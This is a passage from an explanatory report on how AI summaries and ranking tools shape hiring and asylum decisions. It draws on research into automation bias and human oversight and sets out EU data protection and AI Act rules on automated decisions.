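The evaluative sentences did not consistently disadvantage any racial or gender group. A company that compared average scores by group would find nothing wrong, even though an individual's score could depend on her name. Most of the unstable cases were also unstable when the researchers ran the model again with the same name, so a company could find many of them by generating each summary twice. The experiment's main weakness is that models did the scoring, and recruiters may react more or less strongly to such wording.

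None of these studies of CV and care summaries tested the newest models. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) covers more recent ones, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, but it tests how they evaluate CVs, not how they summarise them. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models they tested overgeneralised more than the older ones. Today's models may well summarise better, but an organisation would have to test the one it uses to find out.

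### Selection criteria as headings

A tool can influence a decision through layout alone. Suppose the company asks for a summary under its three criteria, "team leadership", "customer service" and "numeracy". These headings help a recruiter find the relevant evidence quickly. But if the tool doesn't classify the repair workshop as leadership, it will leave the first heading blank, which looks like a failure to meet an essential criterion. The tool will also drop anything that fits none of the three headings, including information that might have changed the recruiter's mind about what the job needs.

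The criteria may also come from an AI tool. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. The recruiters believed that they had the final say, but AI tools were helping to define the qualifications for a job, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates. A recruiter may be free to disagree with every summary and still judge candidates by criteria that a tool suggested. The interviews cannot show how common this is or how many hiring decisions it changed.

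### Do summaries change what readers decide?

Experiments suggest that people often follow summaries rather than treat them with suspicion, which makes errors in summaries matter more. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on publicly debated issues, some with an AI summary at the top. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none did.

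Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, compared the influence of a summary with that of the material it summarises. They asked 278 people to rate four products, including a camera and a dog lead, on a five-point scale. Participants rated each product after seeing its description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after four actual reviews. Some participants saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers had edited Amazon's summaries to make a favourable and an unfavourable version of each.

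On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points towards the summary's view. The study's estimates imply a shift of about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. When people read the summary first, an unfavourable one moved them by about 1.5 points and a favourable one by about 0.3. Part of that gap may come from the product descriptions, which could have already given people a good opinion of the product and left little room to improve it.

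Reading the original reviews helped. When the reviews contradicted the summary, people moved towards the reviews, even if they had seen the summary first. But participants had to look at the reviews, whereas a recruiter can choose whether to open a file. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so people may not be good at judging how much a summary has affected them.

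Experienced recruiters also respond to how a summary presents a candidate, although they have more practice than someone choosing a camera for a friend and are making a very different decision. Seshadri and colleagues showed six HR professionals pairs of summaries of the same candidate, without the CV. Four favoured summaries that put numbers on the candidate's achievements, and one preferred those without numbers.

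### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The UK Home Office has tested summaries in asylum cases, where the stakes are much higher. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the tool as an aid for decision-makers to familiarise themselves with a case, and says it cannot replace any part of the decision-making process. The department also piloted a second tool that searches and summarises its policy information on applicants' home countries.

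The summarising pilot ran in two eight-week phases, in May and June and in September and October 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. The participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less on average reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72.

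Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing from the pilot and sent those cases through the normal process. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar quality. This is reassuring about summaries that have passed a specialist's check, but it doesn't show what decision-makers would have done with the faulty 9%. In a full rollout, keeping the check would take up specialists' time and offset some of the 23 minutes saved, while dropping it would leave decision-makers to find the faults themselves.

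Checking the summaries against the transcript would have been laborious, because they had no references to it. The designers left references out of the pilot to keep the tool technically simple. Some decision-makers reported that they saved little time as a result, so references might have made the tool faster to use as well as safer.

Only 26 people answered the first survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in it. The Home Office discarded the second survey because it had just six responses.

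The Home Office also interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. Given Wang and colleagues' results, their answers are weak evidence that the summaries had no influence. Outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups for the most common nationality but, according to the evaluation, the pilot was too small to test for all the differences that might matter.

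Critics focused on the 9%. In Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, Tim Squirrell of the campaign group Foxglove called on the Home Office to pause the rollout until it explained how it would deal with such errors. Foxglove had also asked for the tool's equality impact assessment, which the Home Office declined to provide. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warned of further errors when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English.

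Campaigners and lawyers also disputed that the tool only assists. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law website, argues that both of the Home Office's tools create new text for the decision-maker instead of just organising the existing material, and so "funnel" and "filter" that material. *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event notice from the London university SOAS, adds that applicants are not told when officials use the tools in their cases. Applicants who don't know a summary exists cannot point out what it omits.

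In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the government said that specialists had reviewed every summary and removed the faulty ones, and that the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the evaluation methods. It also accepted that users' lack of confidence would need to be explored further in a full rollout.

Accounts of the tool's status conflict. In *Saving time, risking lives*, Alsherif (2026) wrote on 14 January that the Home Office would roll it out that month, but a government written answer, undated in the published copy, said this had not yet happened. In the latest official statement, on 24 March, the minister Alex Norris described both tools only as having been piloted "to date" (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). In June, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) called for an independent investigation, and for consultation with civil society and guidance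 for caseworkers before any future deployment.

### How many people could this exclude?

A rough calculation shows how a small error rate can turn into wrongful exclusions:

wrongful exclusions = applications × share of summaries missing a material fact × share of originals not opened × chance that the fact would change the result

Suppose the company receives 10,000 applications and 4% of the summaries, or 400, miss a material fact. If recruiters don't open the original application in 80% of those cases, they will miss the fact in 320. If the missing fact would have changed the result in one in ten of those 320 cases, the company has wrongly excluded 32 people. These rates are invented for illustration.

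The result depends heavily on how many originals the recruiters open. The last column assumes ten minutes for each one:

| Originals opened | Wrongful exclusions | Time spent on originals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 hours |
| 20% | 32 | 333 hours |
| 50% | 20 | 833 hours |
| 80% | 8 | 1,333 hours |
| All | 0 | 1,667 hours |

Opening files at random is a slow way to find these mistakes, since every additional 1,000 files takes about 167 hours and prevents four wrongful exclusions. If the company instead halved the share of faulty summaries to 2%, it would prevent 16 without any more reading. At the Home Office's fault rate of 9%, wrongful exclusions would rise from 32 to 72 if every fault were a missing material fact, which the evaluation does not establish.

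The calculation assumes that recruiters are as likely to open the file behind a faulty summary as any other. In practice they will probably open the files of applicants who look promising, and applicants look less promising when the summary omits their best experience. If recruiters opened only 5% of the files behind the 400 faulty summaries, the company would wrongly exclude 38 people, even if recruiters still opened 20% of all files. If the tool flagged those summaries as possibly incomplete, and recruiters opened 80% of the files behind them, the number would fall to eight. Reading those 320 files would take about 53 hours. A real tool would miss some gaps and flag some complete summaries, and recruiters can overlook a fact even with the file open, so the actual reduction in wrongful exclusions would be smaller.

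### What does a neutral summary look like?

A summary is more likely to stay on the assisting side of the line if it has fixed headings, quotations linked to the source, no adjectives of merit and a clear statement of what is missing. For the woman with the workshop, it might look like this:

- **Work and volunteering:** Ran a repair workshop for two years with four volunteers. "I planned the rota and trained new volunteers" (answer 2, with a link).
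- **Education:** School certificate (CV, page 1, with a link).
- **Not found:** Dates for the workshop. The tool could not read page 3 of the CV.

Every summary should use the same headings in the same order, following the application form rather than the selection criteria. This leaves less room for the model to emphasise some parts of an application over others, and makes it easier to notice if a whole part is missing.

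Quotations keep the applicant's own caveats, such as "on a good day", and a link lets the reader check the context in a few seconds. Software can also confirm that the quoted words appear in the original, which would catch an invented quotation but not a genuine one that misleads because it leaves out the next sentence.

Banning words such as "strong", "limited" and "impressive" is a good start, but Llama's two descriptions of the same chief executive candidate contained no such words. The tool should also leave out any sentence about how well the applicant fits the job. In Nghiem and colleagues' experiment, the wording of that sentence changed with the applicant's name more than that of any other sentence. A summary's neutrality also matters under the EU's AI Act, which a later section covers.

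When a summary lists gaps in an application, "not found" should mean only that the tool searched for something and did not find it, not that the applicant lacks it. Otherwise a recruiter may read the list as reasons to reject the applicant. The list should also include pages that the tool could not read, because that is when opening the file is most likely to help.

Software can enforce some of these properties, but together they make a summary longer and duller, so it will probably save less time than a fluent paragraph would. They also don't guarantee that the tool has found every important fact. If the summary leaves out the workshop and the recruiter rejects the applicant without opening her file, the summary has filtered her out, even if it is perfectly neutral.

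## Does a person who reviews the AI's output really make the decision?

A recruiter can open the file and still do whatever the tool suggested. The recruiter makes the decision only if there is *meaningful human involvement*, which is review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. The hiring software can record a human decision even when any of these four is missing. A later section covers the legal tests, but there is also considerable evidence on what reviewers do in practice.

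### Why people agree with the machine

Much of that evidence concerns automation bias. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, separates it into two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the system did not alert them, and commission errors when they follow its advice despite evidence against it. A recruiter makes a commission error if she reads about the repair workshop but still rejects the applicant because the tool put "not met" next to "team leadership". She makes an omission error if she doesn't open the file because the tool, which is supposed to flag incomplete summaries, failed to flag this one.

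High application volume and time pressure probably make both errors more likely, because checking an output takes minutes while agreeing with it takes a second. The recruiter also has less reason to check a confident output such as "not met" than a tentative one such as "one passage may be relevant", which gives her something specific to read.

A better tool can make people worse at reviewing its output. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. This is called "falling asleep at the wheel". If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a recruiter who checks every output will usually find nothing wrong, and few people would stay alert doing that all afternoon.

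The organisation's own rules can add to the problem. Green mentions that some American agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overriding an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing quicker than overriding. Overruling the tool also exposes a recruiter to more blame, because she can't point to its score if she turns out to be wrong. Requiring a short reason for agreeing as well would make the two choices more equal.

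Some recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed described deferring to a tool without feeling they had lost control. One said she didn't have to double-check the candidates her AI tool filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the agent did only what she told it. She may well be responsible, but that doesn't give her any information about the candidates.

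The interviews also raise doubts about recruiters' competence and authority. One junior recruiter was trying to depend less on ChatGPT so that she would always be able to do her job without it. Several others used AI because their employers had told them to. Only 19 of the 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn took part, so these recruiters may not be typical.

### Three ways to arrange a review

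How much automation bias matters depends on what the reviewer sees, and when. An organisation can arrange the review in three ways:

- The recruiter reads the application and records a judgement, and only then sees the tool's output.
- The recruiter sees the application and the output together.
- The recruiter sees only the applications that the tool has passed on.

A recruiter who judges an application before seeing the tool's assessment forms a view the tool hasn't influenced. If she has written "met" and the tool then shows "not met", one of the two assessments is probably missing something, and she can look again. However, judging first saves no reading time, so a company with 10,000 applications is unlikely to do it for all of them.

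When the AI's output and the application appear together, the recruiter can check one against the other, but she may see the output before she has formed a view. The experiments described next mostly tested this arrangement.

If the recruiter sees only the applications the tool forwards, she cannot help anyone it has excluded, even if she distrusts the tool completely and reads each of the 600 files twice.

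### When the recommendation is biased

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow a biased recommendation when the CVs are in front of them. The results come from 528 people in the United States, recruited online. In each of four rounds, a participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so that the researchers could discard rounds in which a participant wasn't paying attention. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

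Participants had no AI in the first round. In the other three they saw simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models had preferred white candidates, and also tested the same bias in reverse. Choosing three of the four qualified candidates meant favouring one group, so the researchers could estimate how likely participants were to pick both white candidates and only one of the others:

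| Whom the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants copied it almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Their choices differed significantly from the AI's only when it recommended candidates from just one group, and even then they followed its recommendations in 85% to 91% of cases.

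Having a low opinion of the AI did little to stop participants from following it. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when the AI's severe bias matched common stereotypes, but changed them a great deal when the bias went against stereotypes. They may have found the stereotyped bias easier to spot. Both findings come from exploratory analyses.

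Some participants took an implicit association test, which lasts about five minutes and measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before choosing candidates. They were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues did find a significant interaction between the order of the tasks and the status of the job, but it did not involve the AI's recommendations. The test may therefore have made people stereotype less in general without making them less dependent on the AI.

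Participants' deference to the AI was also less foolish than the experiment makes it look. There were four equally good candidates for three places, so using the AI's advice to break the tie was not unreasonable. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed it to a plainly bad choice. Still, a tie-breaker that keeps favouring one group is discriminatory, and a recruiter who sees only a few of the choices has little chance of noticing the pattern.

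### Do professionals do better?

Few of Wilson and colleagues' participants were probably recruiters, although hiring experience did not seem to affect the results. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, such as adding up numbers, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

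A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals were still just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from causing discrimination.

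The "just as likely" finding is consistent with overseers rarely following the AI. An earlier account of the same study, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". These professionals may have deferred to the AI much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Their own preferences were also a source of bias. Italians tended to prefer Italian applicants and Germans preferred Germans, and the fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. A reviewer can therefore fail to correct a biased tool and can also override a fair one in a biased way. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

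The most encouraging evidence comes from recruiters doing their ordinary work. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system gave the recruiter a list of candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through the list before searching the database, or skip the list and just search.

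Kaya and Bogers measured whether suitably qualified men and women had similar chances of being selected. By this measure, the recruiters' own searches were fairer than the AI's suggestions, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions before doing their own searches.

Jobindex let recruiters choose whether to use the suggestions for each vacancy. They often decided by how hard the vacancy looked or which industry it was in, so the vacancies where they used the suggestions may have differed from the others in other ways. The search results hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which may also have helped. The study measured gender balance but not whether the candidates were good at the job, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

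The result is still important because these recruiters had many advantages that reviewers elsewhere lack. On average, they viewed about 106 CVs and contacted 23 candidates per vacancy, and they could find people who were not on the AI's list. They were also adding people to a list, whereas a recruiter with 10,000 applications has to reject most of them. The study is therefore good evidence for letting people search beyond what the AI suggests, but it is little evidence about recruiters who see only the applications that a filter lets through.

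### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green is concerned about laws and policies that treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that the reviewer can do the job. He surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and material on American risk assessment tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human input to be "meaningful".

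Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An organisation can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and often they don't. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, often overruled advice to release defendants, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. When the managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study overruled a test, they also chose badly, hiring staff who left sooner. The policies say that "meaningful" oversight requires reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information, but Green finds little evidence that people can do this reliably.

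Second, he argues that a human reviewer can make a faulty tool look acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then answer criticism by saying that its staff check the algorithm. If something goes wrong, the staff take the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen to use it.

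Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence. The same applies to an employer's AI tool that "assists but does not decide". A useful tool will change who gets hired in some cases, so the employer has to decide which changes to accept.

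He does not conclude that governments should remove the human reviewers. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A private employer has no comparable public process, but it could still ask for the same kind of evidence before relying on reviewers.

One reply is that the evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. He himself mentions a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the Danish recruiters are a newer example. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) examines how the design of the system, the individual overseer and the working environment affect whether oversight works.

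*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) discusses the more specific proposal that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In hiring, this would mean that a recruiter can change the outcome, find out what she needs to know and keep her attention on the task, and that she wants to get it right. A recruiter who never sees 8,400 applications lacks epistemic access to them, however conscientious she is. An organisation can check whether its recruiters meet these conditions, but the list does not refute Green, because an organisation can list the conditions and still fail to meet them.

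Another reply is that people review decisions for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as correcting bias. An applicant may reasonably want a person to answer for a rejection, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool, but someone who only clicked "approve" can hardly do that.

### Would it help to judge first?

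Green sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see an algorithm's suggestion. This is an example of a "cognitive forcing function", a design feature that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations of its recommendations did.

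The features had two drawbacks. People tended to like and trust a system less the better they performed with it, so recruiters may resist the version that helps them most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so a company may get the least improvement from the recruiters who most want a shortcut.

Later results do not settle how much it matters whether people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the professionals stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any recommendation, and the discriminatory AI still affected their choices. But saying that education matters is easier than judging a particular applicant, so this was not a proper test of judging first. At Jobindex, the fairest lists came from recruiters who saw the AI's suggestions before doing their own search. Their own search may have helped,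 regardless of the order.

Evidence on other remedies is mixed. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, while Wilson and colleagues cite others in which explanations reduced overreliance, especially on difficult tasks. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Surati and colleagues suggest making recruiters explain the reasoning behind a gut feeling before they see automated content. This seems sensible, but their interviews did not test it.

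Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI had any influence. If a recruiter sees "reject" and then rejects the applicant, nobody can tell whether she agreed or just followed the recommendation. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) had workers make a choice before seeing a recommendation. A company with 10,000 applications could do the same with a random 200, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. If recruiters first wanted to advance 40 people whom the tool would reject, and changed their minds about 36 of them after seeing its recommendations, the tool would be deciding most of those cases. Someone would still have to read the 36 applications to find out whether the changes were right.

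### Was there time to review anything?

None of this helps if recruiters have no time to read. The company's 10,000 applications would take this long:

| Time per application | Total | For one recruiter working 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 833 hours | 21 weeks |
| 1 minute | 167 hours | 4 weeks |
| 10 seconds | 28 hours | Less than a week |

Five minutes is enough to read a CV and skim a few written answers. In ten seconds, a recruiter can read a name and a score and click a button, but cannot check whether the score is right. Wilson and colleagues gave their participants about one minute for each qualified CV, to match the time pressure of real screening.

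Claims about time savings can be used to check whether reviewers had enough time to review each application. If reading an application used to take five minutes on average and a tool saves 90% of that time, reviewers have an average of 30 seconds for each one.

Recruiters are unlikely to divide that time equally. Suppose the static rule has already removed 1,000 applicants. Reading the other 9,000 applications for five minutes each would take 750 hours, and a 90% saving leaves 75. If the recruiters spend five minutes on each of the top 600, they use 50 of those hours, which leaves about 11 seconds for each of the other 8,400. A company that reports such a saving cannot also claim that its recruiters carefully reviewed every rejection.

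Vendors and their customers publish figures like this. Wilson and colleagues cite a customer case study in which Unilever reported that AI screening tools had cut its hiring time by 90%. But "hiring time" could mean the days between an application and an offer, which a company can shorten without its recruiters reading any less. The calculation requires the hours recruiters spent on applications, which is the figure to ask for.

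A real review is more plausible when the AI saves less time. The Home Office's asylum summaries cut the time spent on transcripts by 32%, which still left about 49 minutes per case. A 32% cut would leave the company's recruiters 3.4 minutes per application, down from five.

The time available for each application can also shrink even if the company adopts no new tool. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that applicants' use of AI was bringing in more irrelevant applications. If the company received 20,000 applications and still had 833 hours to read them, each would get two and a half minutes.

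A careful review is impossible without enough time, but reviewers who have the time may still not do one. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study put AI summaries of interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were also available, but he said people very rarely looked at them.

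## Where do European Union rules put the line?

Two European Union laws are relevant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions about people, so it matters how a recruiter uses a tool's output. The AI Act regulates the tool itself, mainly according to what its developer intends it to do. A hiring manager who relies on AI summaries and never opens the transcripts could therefore create a problem under the GDPR without changing the tool's status under the AI Act.

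### When is a score already the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits *solely automated decisions*, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement. The GDPR's examples include online recruitment with no human intervention. There are three exceptions: the organisation needs the decision to enter into or perform a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to look at the case.

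The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 can apply to a company that only supplies scores, even when somebody else makes the final decision. The case, C-634/21, is usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and gives the results to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had provided negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only informed its customers and that they made the decisions themselves.

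The Court read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. It reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score if it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated it.

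The judgment partly answers Binns and Veale's question about where in a process the decision happens. It can happen when the software produces the score, even if a person clicks a button later. This is a clear problem for the company with 10,000 applications, because it drew only on the tool's ranking for the 8,400 applicants whose applications nobody read.

The 600 applications that recruiters did read are harder to judge, because the Court did not say how closely someone has to follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement does not prove that the recruiters relied on the scores, because the tool may be picking out applicants they would have rejected anyway. Having recruiters judge a sample of applications before seeing the scores could help show whether the scores influence their decisions.

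It is also unclear how far the judgment applies beyond scores. A neutral summary contains no conclusion about the applicant, so it would be odd to call it a decision. But a recruiter who rejects somebody from the summary alone cannot tell the applicant what the tool left out, which is close to the gap in protection that worried the Court. A "not met" beside an essential criterion looks much more like SCHUFA's score. The treatment of static rules is uncertain too. The ICO, a British regulator, considers that a yes-or-no "kill question" involves no decision, but a court that reads "decision" this broadly might disagree.

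However, Article 22 does not always prevent software from excluding people. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 describe an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular job. The authorities accept that it may be impossible in practice to find suitable candidates without first sifting out irrelevant applications automatically, and that the sifting may then fall under the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. It is debatable whether 10,000 applications are enough, because the company could read them all, although this would be expensive. Even if the exception applied, all 8,400 applicants could ask for a person to look at their case.

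### What can a rejected applicant ask?

The Court ruled on explanations of automated assessments in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that a firm could explain to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the firm considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or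 the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

An explanation of that kind would show the woman with the repair workshop what to dispute. The company might tell her that the tool gave a lot of weight to leading a team, found no sign of this in her application, and would have ranked her 580th instead of 4,127th if it had counted the workshop. But the company would have to check this by running the tool again on a changed application. With the fragile ranking models that Seshadri and colleagues tested, replacing the line breaks might have moved her just as far.

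The GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation at least for solely automated decisions, but its wording is less clear about other decisions. This gives an employer a reason to claim that a person decides, since it may then owe the applicant less. *SCHUFA* makes this claim less useful, because Article 22 still applies when a nominal decision-maker follows the score. An applicant is in a weaker position if a recruiter rejected her after reading a poor summary. She can ask for a copy of her data, which may well include the summary, but she would have to know or suspect that one exists.

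### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which an organisation may automate one. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The company could then defend an automated first sift much more easily, because it would no longer matter that recruiters could have read the applications.

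AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal for making automated decisions easier where current law generally bans them. Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have had doubts too. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text no longer appeared to include the changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this.

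The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main amendments to the GDPR, including new wording on pseudonymised data, a definition of scientific research and a longer deadline for reporting data breaches. Article 22 is not on the list, which fits EDRi's reading of the earlier draft, although a short summary can omit an amendment. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own position. The current Article 22 and the Court's reading of it remain in force until the two institutions agree on a text.

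### Which tools does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including tools intended to analyse and filter job applications or to evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Annex III also covers tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. The list is exhaustive and has no general entry for grants, so a foundation's AI tool for ranking research proposals would probably fall outside it. An employer may use a high-risk ranking tool, but the developer has to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

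Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does only one of four kinds of task. The fullest guide to this exemption is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The Commission calls the exemption a "filter", which has nothing to do with filtering applicants. These are the four tasks, with examples from the draft:

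| Exempt task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Checking a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register |
| Improving the result of human work that is already complete | Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in anonymised hiring records |
| Preparing for an assessment | Organising information from CVs in a database that recruiters search |

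The four tasks are exempt because a system that does only one of them should not have *material influence* on a decision, meaning an effect on its substance and so its outcome. The European Commission wants developers to read the exemption narrowly, because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A developer cannot claim it simply by arguing that the tool is low-risk in some other way. A tool that does one of the four tasks still loses the exemption if it profiles people.

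In the hiring example, the first few steps and part of the last one are easy to classify. The draft treats detecting incomplete forms, converting scans into text and acknowledging applications as procedural tasks. Scoring, ranking and shortlisting are high-risk, and one of the draft's examples, a firm that uses AI to screen CVs or draw up shortlists for apprenticeships, closely resembles the company in the hiring example. Most of the hard cases fall between these two groups, where a tool summarises applications or compares them with criteria.

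The CV database is an instructive case, because another example in the draft looks similar and comes out the other way. A recruitment agency enters criteria such as years of experience, and its tool searches CV databases and other sources and generates a shortlist. The Commission considers this tool high-risk. In the exempt case the tool organises the information and a recruiter searches it, whereas in the other case the tool identifies the matching people. A search function that sorts its results by relevance could blur that difference quickly. (The draft isn't entirely tidy here either. It calls the CV database a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks.)

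A static rule alone normally falls outside the AI Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, but combining the rule with AI can change this. In the draft's border-control example, an AI system calculates group statistics and ordinary rule-based software applies them to named travellers. Neither part is high-risk alone, but the combination is. By the same reasoning, if a language model extracts each applicant's years of experience and a static rule then rejects everybody with fewer than three, the company should expect the whole arrangement to count as high-risk.

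### Why adding a person does not help

Under Article 22, a competent person with time to read the application can turn an automated decision into a human one. That review has almost no effect on how the tool is classified under the AI Act. The European Commission explains in paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft that classification depends on the system's purpose, which a human reviewer does not change. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a developer cannot exempt a tool just by adding a requirement for human review. However, how people use the output can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory.

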